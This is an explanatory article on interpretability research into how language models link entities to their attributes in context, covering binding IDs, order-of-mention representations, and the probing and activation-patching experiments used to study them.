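# Where language models keep the link between an entity and its attribute

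## What it means to ask where a fact is stored

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. When the text describes several people or things, the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, which researchers call *binding*. An *entity* is the person or thing a statement is about, and an *attribute* is the property or value that the text gives it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, illustrate the need for binding by noting that people can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, although both scenes contain the same colours and shapes. A list of those colours and shapes would not be enough for a person or a language model to tell the scenes apart.

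### The binding task

The standard example comes from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). A model is given the sentences "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by the question "Which city does Bob live in?" To answer correctly with Bangkok, the model needs two facts. It learned during training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and that fact is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. The fact that this Bob lives in Thailand's capital appears only in the prompt, so the model must store it in the temporary numbers it computes while processing the prompt.

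In the general task, a context pairs *n* entities, e₀ to eₙ₋₁, with *n* attributes, a₀ to aₙ₋₁. A query then names one entity, eₖ, and the model should put high probability on the answer that matches aₖ. Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 contexts and queried every entity in each. Querying every entity matters because a model that always chose the last country would get Bob right and Alice wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use a harder version with six or eight pairs and distracting text before the query. They draw new names and attributes at random for every trial, so that a name gives no clue to its attribute. They compare every score with 1/K, the chance of randomly guessing the right one of the K attributes in the text.

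### What left-to-right attention rules out

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token position, called the *hidden state* at that position and layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector already there, and the running sum is the position's *residual stream*. Qwen3-32B, the model that Bogdan and Lindsey mainly studied, has 64 layers. If every word and full stop counts as one token, the sentences about Alice and Bob have 18 tokens, which gives more than a thousand hidden states before the question begins.

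Information moves between positions only through *attention*. In each layer, a position computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position it can attend to. The better the match, the more information it copies from that position into its own residual stream. The model produces its answer from the last token of the prompt, the *final position*, so the information needed to produce "Bangkok" has to reach that position.

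In most current language models, attention runs in one direction. Position *j* can influence position *i* only if *j* ≤ *i* (*Transformers are RNNs*, 2020). The model enforces this by adding minus infinity to the matching score of every later position, which makes that position's weight zero. One practical benefit, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the keys and values at past tokens never change, so software can store and reuse them for each new token.

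The model computes all its hidden states at the token "Alice" without any input from "France". They would be the same if the sentence went on to mention Thailand, or no country at all, so the first mention of Alice cannot hold her attribute. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) makes the same point about "Tim loves tea", where no information can pass from "tea" back to "Tim". Because this argument rests on the architecture, it is stronger than any failed attempt at decoding could be. If an experimenter pairs names and countries at random, no decoder can predict the country from the hidden states at "Alice" better than chance.

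But the argument applies only to the first mention. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B sentences with the same opening and different endings. The states over the shared opening were necessarily identical. When they wrote each sentence twice and took the states from the second copy, the states over the opening differed, and they were typically closer together for sentences with the same meaning. So if the prompt goes on to ask where Alice lives, the second "Alice" can hold France. In "France is where Alice lives", even the first "Alice" could hold it, because the name comes after the country.

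The argument also does not apply to every kind of language model. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied the encoders of BART and T5, older models in which attention runs both ways across the input. One set of texts lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. A linear classifier recovered the full final contents of about 75% of beakers from the tokens of each beaker's initial description, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed. In a left-to-right model, those tokens could not have reflected the later instructions.

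Every token from "France" onwards comes late enough to hold Alice's attribute, including "France" itself, the full stop, "Bob", "Thailand" and the words of the question. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of them does.

### Value, link and complete fact

A position can hold all or only part of a fact such as "Alice lives in France", so experiments need to specify what they are looking for. The position can hold the *value*, such as France or Paris. It can hold a *link*, which is information the model can use to identify whose value it is. The link might be Alice's name, or only a label that "Alice" and "France" share, such as "first person mentioned". Feng and Steinhardt call this kind of abstract label a binding ID. The position can also hold the *complete fact*, Alice and France together, so that someone could tell from this hidden state alone that Alice lives in France.

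It is easy to find one of these and report another. In a second text with the countries exchanged, Alice lives in the capital of Thailand and Bob in the capital of France. Decoding France from the hidden state at "France" reveals very little, because the result would be the same in both texts and doesn't show who lives there. If the same state also yields the label "first", that is a real discovery, because the label links the country to a person. But the label alone doesn't identify the country, since in the exchanged text it would appear at "Thailand". Even together, France and "first" show only that the first person lives in France, and one must still go to the token "Alice" to learn who that person is.

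In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. They then replaced the hidden state at the final position with one from a different story. In their example, the correct answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the other. Replacing the state at a late layer changed the model's answer to tea, so that state carried the value itself. Replacing it at a middle layer changed the answer to beer, which was wrong in both stories. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so the middle-layer state carried a pointer to the first drink rather than tea itself.

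### Probing, patching and inspection prompts

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recover a piece of information from hidden states. To probe for Alice's country, a researcher would run the model on thousands of texts, save the hidden state at a chosen position and layer, label each state with Alice's country in that text, and fit the classifier on part of the data. Its accuracy on the rest shows how well the country can be read from that position and layer. Researchers often keep probes linear. The usual reason, reported in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that a more complex classifier may infer features that the network never uses.

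Simple probes can mislead as well. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may succeed just by recognising the word. Similarly, if Alice lived in France in most of the training texts, a probe could score well at the first "Alice", where her country cannot be stored, just by associating her name with France. Pairing names with countries at random removes that shortcut.

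Even a clean success by a probe proves only that the information is available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between availability and causal use as well established. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a wide gap between the two when they tested the final version of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on 400 trials with six pairs each. The model answered 272 trials wrongly, but on 225 of those the probe's first choice was the right attribute.

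A model can answer wrongly even when its output scores still contain the information needed to answer correctly, so a probe that succeeds where the model fails does not show that information was lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha demonstrate this with a small example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final hidden state equal Z, and let the model give the two possible answers the scores (0, Z − 2). Answer 0 always wins, because Z − 2 is either −2 or −1. The model is therefore wrong whenever Z is 1, while a probe of the hidden state is always right. Z can still be recovered from the second score alone. They also fitted comparable decoders to the final hidden state and to the output scores of Pythia-1.4B. On the late model's wrong answers they detected no advantage for the hidden state, but the test was small, with only 193 such answers.

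Testing whether a model uses the information it holds requires intervening on the model. *Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a hidden state in one run with the one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but with the hidden state at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards Paris, the inserted state was sufficient to bring about that answer in the Colosseum run.

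The procedure for Alice and Bob is much the same. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on a second text with other people and countries, copy the hidden states from one position in that text, such as the first country, into the same position in the original, and ask the model about the people. If no answer changed, the position would have no causal role in the task, and if the model answered as though it had read the whole second text, the position would contain all the information in the context. They think both extremes are implausible and hypothesize something in between. They also freeze the states at later tokens, such as "Bob" and "Thailand", at their original values. Otherwise, a change at "France" would spread to everything the model computes afterwards, and nobody could tell which position had mattered.

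An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. It may mean that the relevant information lay elsewhere, which is how *PatchLens* interprets it, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other explanations: the inserted state may be incompatible with the new context, or a redundant circuit may still supply the old answer. Researchers therefore tend to work in two stages, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls exploratory and confirmatory. They first patch components one at a time to find candidates, then patch many at once to check that the candidates account for the whole behaviour.

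Changed answers also need careful interpretation, at least when the researcher adds an artificial vector instead of a state from a real run. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's hidden states towards the answer their probe had decoded, which corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. They note that the unmodified model may not use that direction at all.

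Probing and patching can give opposite results at the same position. Bogdan and Lindsey could decode one character's trait from the tokens that describe the next character, which is like decoding Alice's link to France at "Bob". But patching those later tokens had almost no effect on whether the model reported that someone in the list had the trait. Patching the character's own tokens did change the report.

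An *inspection prompt* uses a language model to decode a hidden state. The researcher inserts the state into a new prompt, and a model, often the one that produced the state, describes in words what it contains. *Patchscopes* (2024) gives "The capital of X is" and "Tell me facts about X" as examples, with the hidden state in place of X. Unlike a probe, an inspection prompt isn't limited to classes the researcher listed in advance. But the decoder also uses its own knowledge. If the state from "France" goes in and "Paris" comes out, then France could probably be read from the state, but Paris may well have come from the decoder.

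Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods for decoding hidden states on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests covered six kinds of general knowledge, such as the currency of a country. Patchscopes, which inserts a single hidden state, averaged 38%. LIT, which trains the decoder and gives it the states from all positions of a layer, averaged 64%. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the original text and the question, without any hidden states. A good score on such a test is therefore not evidence that the decoder found anything in the hidden states beyond the input text.

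Facts given in the context pose a different difficulty. The text itself pairs Alice with France, so recovering the text would count as success, but it is unclear where the joining happens. A decoder that receives the states from every position can join "Alice" and "France" through its own attention, so its correct answer doesn't prove that any single position holds the pairing. Giving the decoder only one hidden state avoids this problem. If the state at "France" alone yields "Alice lives in France", and yields Bob instead when the text swaps the countries, then that state held enough for a decoder to state the complete fact. Only an intervention can show whether the original model ever uses the state this way.

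## Binding IDs store the value and the link separately

In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a language model keeps track of who lives where by giving each pair of person and country an abstract label, called a binding ID, and storing one copy with the person and another with the country. For *n* pairs, the label can be a number *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, whoever the people are. If Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, Alice and France both get 0, and Bob and Thailand both get 1. To name the capital of the country Bob lives in, the model finds Bob's label, finds the country with the same label, and answers with its capital.

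If they are right, the state at "France" holds a value and a link, and the model never needs to copy "Alice" there.

### The formulas and a toy example

According to the hypothesis, only two things at an attribute position affect the model's answers: the attribute *a* and the label *k*. At an entity position, only the entity *e* and the label *k* do. Feng and Steinhardt also propose that the model combines them in the simplest possible way, by adding vectors:

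attribute position: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

entity position: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Here f_A(a) is a vector for the value and b_A(k) is a vector for the label. The second line has the corresponding vectors for the entity. The two label vectors for the same *k* don't have to be equal, as long as the model has some way of matching them.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, with invented values. The first number identifies the person or country, with 10 for Alice, 20 for Bob, 30 for France and 40 for Thailand. The second is the label, 5 for the first pair and 8 for the second. For simplicity, people and countries share the same labels. In this example, f_A(France) is (30, 0), b_A(0) is (0, 5), and the state at "France" is their sum, (30, 5).

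| | Original | Country labels swapped | Both sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at "Alice" | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | (10, 8) |
| State at "France" | (30, 5) | (30, 8) | (30, 8) |
| State at "Bob" | (20, 8) | (20, 8) | (20, 5) |
| State at "Thailand" | (40, 8) | (40, 5) | (40, 5) |
| Answer for Alice | Paris | Bangkok | Paris |
| Answer for Bob | Bangkok | Paris | Bangkok |

In the original, Bob's label is 8, the country with label 8 is Thailand, and the answer is Bangkok. Adding (0, 3) to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" leaves the first numbers unchanged, so each state still represents the same country. But Bob's label now matches France, so the model should answer Paris. Swapping the labels of Alice and Bob as well matches each person with their original country again.

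Trying this on a real model requires the equivalent of (0, 3). An experimenter sees only the sums, which don't determine the label vectors, because adding a vector to every f_A and subtracting it from every b_A leaves the hidden states unchanged. But this also leaves the difference between two labels, b_A(1) − b_A(0), unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt estimated that difference by subtracting the state at the first country from the state at the second and averaging the results over 500 samples, so that the countries' own contributions average out. In the toy example, if France and Thailand each come first half the time, the average state is (35, 5) in first place and (35, 8) in second place, and subtracting gives (0, 3).

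This method captures every consistent difference between the first country and the second, so it can find a label without showing what the label represents in the model.

### Replacing a whole state

Most of the tests used LLaMA-30b, a model from 2023. The names and countries were single tokens, and each prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "Bob lives in the city of", so the next token should be the capital.

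Suppose a second text puts Carol in Italy and David in Japan, and the hidden states at "Italy" replace those at "France" in all layers at once. If the hypothesis is right, the new states contain the value Italy and the label for the first pair in a text, which is also Alice's label. The model's answer should therefore change to Rome for Alice and remain Bangkok for Bob.

LLaMA-30b behaved as predicted. After the replacement, it gave a high probability to the imported country's capital when asked about the first person, and its answer about the second person stayed the same. Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorizability*. They also replaced the first person and the first country together. The model then gave the imported answer when asked about the imported person, as if Carol lived in Rome. When asked about Alice, the original person, it spread its probability about evenly over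 the candidate answers, because no state in the context represented her any more.

This test doesn't show that a label exists. The model could store only the value at "France" and find Alice's country by its place in the text, for example by taking whatever country comes seven words after her name. Replacing France with Italy would then have the same effect.

### Moving a state without changing it

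To rule this out, Feng and Steinhardt moved hidden states to other positions without altering them, which is possible because of the way LLaMA and Pythia models handle position. These models use *rotary position embeddings*. In every layer, before comparing a query with a key, the model rotates each of them by an angle that depends on where its token stands:

match between positions m and n = (R_m W_q x_m)ᵀ (R_n W_k x_n)

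In this formula, x_m and x_n are the hidden states, W_q and W_k turn them into a query and a key, and R_m and R_n are the rotations. The model encodes position only through the rotations and never adds it to the residual stream, so an experimenter can replace R_n with the rotation for another position without changing x_n. The question's tokens then attend to x_n as if it were at that position.

They moved the two people's states past each other, one token at a time, until the states had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. If the model found countries by their place in the text, a full swap would have reversed its answers. Swapping the people had almost no effect, and swapping the countries had a small effect that grew gradually with the distance moved.

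A country became slightly more likely as it moved to a later position, whichever person the question was about. Since the model favours the later country as much for Alice as for Bob, this preference cannot be what links a country to a person. Feng and Steinhardt regard it as a bias and suggest that it comes from the rotary embeddings, which tend to weaken attention to distant tokens. They correct for it by subtracting from each country's score its median over all the questions. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't supply information that the hidden states lack. The accuracies they report, including those below, are the corrected ones.

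This result, called position independence, combines with factorizability to give an informal argument for labels. One can install a state for any country in either pair, and the state's position in the text doesn't matter. So something inside the states must determine which person is linked to which country, and the person's state and the country's state must share it.

But the result is narrower than its name suggests. It shows only that the model does not rely on a state's position at the time of the question. If the model had encoded order of mention in the state while processing the text, that information would have moved with the state. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that the states do encode this order.

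### Swapping only the labels

In the most direct test, which follows the toy example, Feng and Steinhardt added the estimated label difference to the state of the first country and subtracted it from the state of the second. This should swap the countries' labels and leave their values unchanged. They did the same for the people, and then for both at once. They measured accuracy against the original text, so a successful swap should bring it close to zero. As a control, they repeated each test with vectors of the same length in random directions.

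| Labels swapped | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An accuracy of 0.00 to 0.03 means that the model almost always picked the other person's country. If it had only lost track of who lives where, it would have been right about half the time, since it had two countries to choose from. In the last row, adding the vectors in four places restored the original answers. This is even stronger evidence that the vectors don't simply damage the states, because in that case four additions should have done more harm than two.

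Changing the labels also changes what the model infers from them. In a harder task, the text says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland. The question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. On this task, Feng and Steinhardt used the larger LLaMA-65b, which answered correctly 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Swapping one set of labels reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both restored it to 71% and 77%.

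The accuracy measure compares only the two people's answers, so a perfect swap would turn the model's original errors into correct answers. If the model was wrong 27% and 21% of the time before the swap, a perfect swap would give accuracies of 27% and 21% rather than zero. The measured 24% to 28% is close to that, so this result need not be weaker than the one for capitals.

They also tried statements that join three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". They held one of the three fixed and asked the model to get from the second to the third, in all six possible arrangements. For example, the question "Who from Italy likes hunting?" goes from the hobby back to the person. In every arrangement, swapping one set of labels lowered accuracy to at most 0.03, and swapping both restored it to at least 0.99. So the label works in either direction, and the question doesn't have to start from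 the person.

### Which vectors work as labels

Random vectors have no effect, so not every vector can be a label. To find out which can, Feng and Steinhardt first gave two pairs the same label by subtracting the label difference from the second person and the second country. In the toy example, every state would then have the label 5. As expected, the model's accuracy dropped to chance, about 50%. They then gave the two pairs new labels, made by combining two label differences estimated from texts with three pairs, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

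This experiment used LLaMA-13b to save computation. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new labels were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. This was true even of combinations with negative coefficients, which lie well outside the range of labels the model had produced on its own. In the toy example, the model would confuse labels 5 and 5.1 but easily tell 5 from 20 or −10, although no text would have led it to use 20 or −10.

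The labels are therefore more like points in a space than a fixed list of names. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare these labels, since the matching score in attention could measure distance, but they did not look for such heads. The later paper *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) identifies a subspace in which the states of bound words, such as "Greg" and "nurse", are similar, and uses it to decode statements from hidden states.

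Labels also transfer between tasks. For texts about three people and three capitals, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and added label differences estimated from either the same task or another. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from the capitals task itself, 0.80 with differences from texts about people's favourite fruits, and 0.71 with differences from texts about coloured shapes. It was only 0.47 with differences from short biographies, whose attributes run to a whole sentence. Adding nothing gave 0.30 and adding random vectors gave 0.31, compared with 0.33 for chance.

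The most informative source of labels was a task called PARALLEL, which lists all the people before all the countries, as in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." Labels from PARALLEL gave an accuracy of 0.87, practically the same as the task's own labels. In the ordinary texts, each person shares a sentence with the right country, so the label might mean only "in the same sentence". PARALLEL rules this out because everyone is in the same sentence, and Bob comes between Alice and France. The label therefore doesn't encode a grammatical relation that only the ordinary texts contain.

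### What each position holds

All these experiments froze the later tokens of the context in the states they had when Alice lived in France. This makes the result stronger in one respect. Any of those tokens could have held a copy of Alice's country, but the answer still changed, so the model was not relying on such copies, if they existed.

Freezing does not show how the model assigns the labels. The model forms the label at "Alice" without any input from "France". It then has to give "France" a matching label, and in PARALLEL another person comes in between. Feng and Steinhardt say that they study how the hidden states store information about the context, not how the model constructs those states.

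They found that the token after the name carries the label too, so in all their experiments "entity position" means both tokens, such as "Alice" and "lives" in "Alice lives in". The same seems to happen when a question repeats the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked a model questions such as which box the medicine is in, and blocked the final position's attention to the queried word in a small set of middle layers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37%, and to 6% when they also blocked attention to the following token. Decoding only the name's token may therefore miss part of what the model uses.

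On this account, the attribute position has the value and a label but not the entity's name. The replacement experiment supports this. The state from "Italy" came from a text about Carol. If it had contained Carol's name, and the model had used that name to determine whose country it was, the state would have been useless for answering questions about Alice. But the model used it for Alice, the first person in the new text, so only the label had to match.

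The state at "France" may still contain a trace of Alice. Her name comes earlier in the text, so attention could have copied it there, and a probe might find it. The experiments show only that the model can answer these questions without it. They also don't show whether the value is France or already Paris, because the replacement covered all layers at that position and would have carried over both.

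If the account is right, recovering "Alice lives in France" requires decoding the states at both "Alice" and "France" and matching their labels. There are exceptions. In one multiple-choice task, the same researchers found that a single position held both the entity and its attribute.

### Larger and later models

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the label swap on models of different sizes from the Pythia and LLaMA families, using three pairs and shifting every label by one position. The swap worked better in larger models, and they conclude that every sufficiently large model in the two families uses binding IDs.

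A cleaner mechanism does not necessarily let a model remember more pairs. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model can take before its recall falls halfway from its single-pair accuracy to chance. Capacity was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs for Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, respectively. A finer measurement on twelve models from several families, with up to 3 billion parameters, did show capacity growing with size. Both measurements cover only behaviour, so they don't show whether models fail because they run out of labels.

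The original results are from 2023, as are LLaMA and Pythia. The closest later test is in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026). They studied Gemma2-9B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B, all smaller than LLaMA-30b. They listed the contents of three boxes, told the model to swap the items in two of them, and asked what one box contained. The model appears to retrieve the object from the token where the text first named it, even though that object has since moved to another box. This fits the idea that the value stays at the attribute position and a separate link determines which entity it belongs to.

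They then tested whether attention matches labels, which Feng and Steinhardt had only speculated about. They selected a group of attention heads that seemed to determine where the model gets its answer, and estimated label differences in the queries and keys of those heads. If the heads match labels, changing the label in the query should shift attention to a different pair, and so should changing the labels in the keys. Making both changes together should cancel out, as in the last column of the toy example.

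This is roughly what happened in Gemma2-9B. Changing the query shifted attention towards the other pair by 2.66 on a logarithmic scale, and changing the keys shifted it by 2.08. Changing both produced a shift of −0.12, close to the −0.28 produced by a random vector. Changing the keys only at the box names moved attention but hardly affected the answer scores, whereas changing them only at the objects affected both. The label at the attribute position therefore matters more for the answer, at least in this model.

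The results were less clear in the other three models. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern, but the shifts were about a tenth as large. In the two Llama models, changing the query had little effect and most of the effect came from changing the keys, so changing both did not cancel out. Oh and Demberg conclude that binding IDs are present in both families but that the heads use them differently. They note that their method assumes labels combine by addition, and would underestimate the mechanism if a model encoded them in some other way. The Llama results could therefore be evidence against matching or against this way of measuring it.

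Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch to see when labels appear. They used sequences of arbitrary tokens that work like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". They then swapped the labels at the final "Bob", using label vectors estimated from other names. In a small transformer with diverse training data, the answer switched to the other attribute in 100% of cases. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Networks seem to learn general labels when their training data leaves no easier way to solve the task.

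Li and Webb got the same 100% from a network without attention, which takes in all the tokens as one long vector. This network has no separate state for each token, so it can't keep labels at an entity or attribute position. A successful label swap therefore shows that a model uses labels, but not where it keeps them. Locating them requires a change at one particular token, such as those made on LLaMA-30b.

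Similar mechanisms may exist outside text. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that models that process both images and text use *position IDs* to retrieve the features of an object in a picture.

These results don't show how far the original account extends to longer texts. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments used two or three entity-attribute pairs at a time. Short lists had given strong evidence that models retrieve information by its position in the list, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this method becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

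## Order of mention as the link

Feng and Steinhardt's experiments show that a shared label connects a person with a country, but not what the label represents. The label could be a simple count, with the model marking Alice and France as first and Bob and Thailand as second. Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui looked for such a count in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* and called it an *ordering ID*.

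### A direction for first, second and third

Their texts describe seven things in seven boxes: "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on. The boxes are the entities and their contents are the attributes. Each text ends with an unfinished answer, such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the hidden states at the box's letter in that answer, here the second "Z", from 1,000 texts.

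They then applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA uses only the hidden states, not each box's place in the list, so unlike a probe, it isn't fitted to find order. In Llama2-7B, the boxes still lined up along the first component from first-mentioned to last-mentioned, whatever their letters and contents. This was clearest in middle layers such as layer 8.

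To find out whether the model uses this direction, they moved the state of the first box along it. One version of the edit uses the average difference between the first box and box *k*, counting from 0:

s = average of (B x_k − B x₀)

x₀* = x₀ + α Bᵀ s

B gives a state's coordinates on the chosen components, Bᵀ turns coordinates back into a full-length vector, and α sets the strength of the edit. With *k* = 3, the edit raised the score of the fourth box's contents and made the model choose them more often.

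In another version, they added equal steps along the direction. In one example, the list was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question was about the first box. One step changed the answer from coffee to stone, two or three steps gave map, and four, five and six steps gave string, watch and meat. The answer was never coat. Their explanation is that each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or skip the next.

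They found the same pattern in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, which was fine-tuned on code. They also found it in five other tasks about people who sell, move or bring things. In Llama2-7B, the edit raised the score of the fifth item by at most about 5. These scores are logarithmic, so a rise of 5 makes an answer about 150 times as likely relative to one whose score hasn't changed. In Float-7B, the largest rise was about 10, and they suggest that training on code made the model more sensitive to order. But they used a larger α for Float-7B, which made each step about 1.7 times as long, so the two rises aren't directly comparable.

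All these states come from the question, and by then the model has read the list and may have copied a box's place in it. The experiments don't show what the state at "coffee" contains or how the model gets from the box in the question to the coffee. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the same order information in the queries and keys that attention compares.

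### Order is not token position

A box that comes later in the list also has a later token position, so the direction might encode token position instead of order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui tested this by putting filler of different lengths before the list, such as "I will find out that", which shifts every token in the list but keeps the order the same. A state's value on the first component correlated highly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler. They also repeated a fixed statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z", so that boxes with different places in the list stood at the same token position, and the boxes still lined up by order.

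In another control, the edit worked much as before with a long row of "ah, ah" between the first pair and the second. If one step along the direction moved the state to the token position where the next box used to be, the edited state would have pointed to an "ah", and the model should not have named the second box's contents.

They also removed the relation itself. In one such text, an apple is mentioned, Box E is "somewhere else", and a bell and Box F are "scattered around", so nothing is in a box. The order values of each item and its counterpart were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original texts. The direction therefore records order whether or not the text links the items to the boxes. Anyone decoding facts from hidden states by matching "first" with "first" would wrongly conclude that the apple is in Box E.

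A record of order also fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model still answers correctly after its states have changed places. They moved the states after the model had processed the text, so any record of order in a state moved with it.

Reordering the sentences that state the facts makes the model compute new hidden states. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested this with pairs of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." He recorded the hidden state at the final position after "What does Alice eat?", subtracted it from the state after "What does Bob eat?", and averaged the differences over many texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference for new pairs of names had an average cosine of 0.93 with this vector, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. When Bob's sentence came first, the vector nearly reversed, with a cosine of −0.93. It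 would have stayed the same if it had represented the change from Alice to Bob. The cosine after reordering was −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhou then added such vectors to the final position in new lists of four facts. For example, adding the vector from first to second should make a model asked about the first person answer with the second person's food. Qwen gave the intended answer in 84.1% of cases, Gemma in 53.9% and Llama in 36.2%, compared with at most 0.01% for random vectors of the same length. Replacing the state with the one from the model's run on the other question worked in 92% to 97% of cases. The average vector therefore reproduces most of the effect of replacing the state in Qwen, but much less of it in Llama.

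### What an attribute's state contains about its owner

These results concern the question, whereas *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examines the attribute's own token, in texts that give each entity several attributes. A typical story has three entities and four relations. For example, a table is manufactured in Australia, designed in Italy, exported to Germany and banned in Mexico, and the story then gives four countries each for a brush and a third object.

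Dai and colleagues gave every attribute two numbers, one for its entity and one for its relation, with entities and relations each numbered in order of first appearance. A single number wouldn't distinguish a brush designed in France from one manufactured there. Australia is (1, 1) and Italy is (1, 2). If the brush is designed in France, France is (2, 2).

They predicted the two numbers from the hidden states at the attribute tokens in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used *partial least squares*, which finds the directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with the numbers. Unlike PCA, it is fitted to the labels, so it works like a probe. A few directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. Plotted on the first two directions, the states formed a rough grid, with attributes grouped by entity along one direction and by relation along the other.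 They call each place on the grid a *cell*.

The state at "France" thus encodes its owner as "second entity" and not necessarily as "brush". Dai and colleagues tested how accurately this order can be predicted in a less direct case. The text says that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, then that the person living in Singapore is male and the person living in Canada is female. From the state at "female", they predicted whether it belongs to the first or second person mentioned. Accuracy was 0.95 when the text followed gender stereotypes and 0.94 when it went against them, so the prediction did not depend on what the model associates with nurses and CEOs. In this example, though, "female" is also the second gender mentioned, so the state could encode the order of the genders instead of the order of the people. Distinguishing the two would require texts that give the second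 person's gender first.

To test whether the model uses the grid, they moved attribute states around on it:

h* = h + α Wᵀ (p − W h)

Here h is the state at an attribute such as "Berlin", W h is its place on the grid, p is a target point, and α controls how far the state moves towards p. In the story, Sean lives in Perm and Jose in Berlin. The question is "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model has to infer that it should name a current home. The question takes this form because a direct one would let the model find Berlin by matching words.

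Dai and colleagues moved each attribute's state towards 10,000 sampled points and measured the model's score for that attribute. Berlin scored highest when its state was in the cell for Jose and current home, and its score fell smoothly as the state moved away. Larger pushes along the grid directions reduced accuracy more, whereas pushes in random directions had little or no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information at the attribute position when deciding whether Berlin is the right answer.

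The relation number depends on more than an attribute's place in the sentence. In some stories, the attributes of the second and third entities were shuffled, so that a city someone loves could come before the city of his birth. Each relation kept the number it had for the first entity. Directions fitted on the original stories still predicted the numbers in the shuffled ones, and vice versa, with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar places on the grid. The model therefore seems to encode something about what the relation means as well as when it first appeared.

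A decoder fitted to one kind of text also doesn't transfer fully to another. In a shorter conference version of their study, Dai and colleagues report that directions learned on one topic typically reached an R² of 0.45 to 0.8 on another. In the full paper, they improved this by shifting the states by the average difference between the topics. However, they computed a separate shift for each cell, so the correction requires knowing an attribute's cell in advance, and some improvement is almost automatic. Their stories were synthetic, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. In real documents, they found the signal only where the text resembled the stories used for fitting.

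### What the model counts

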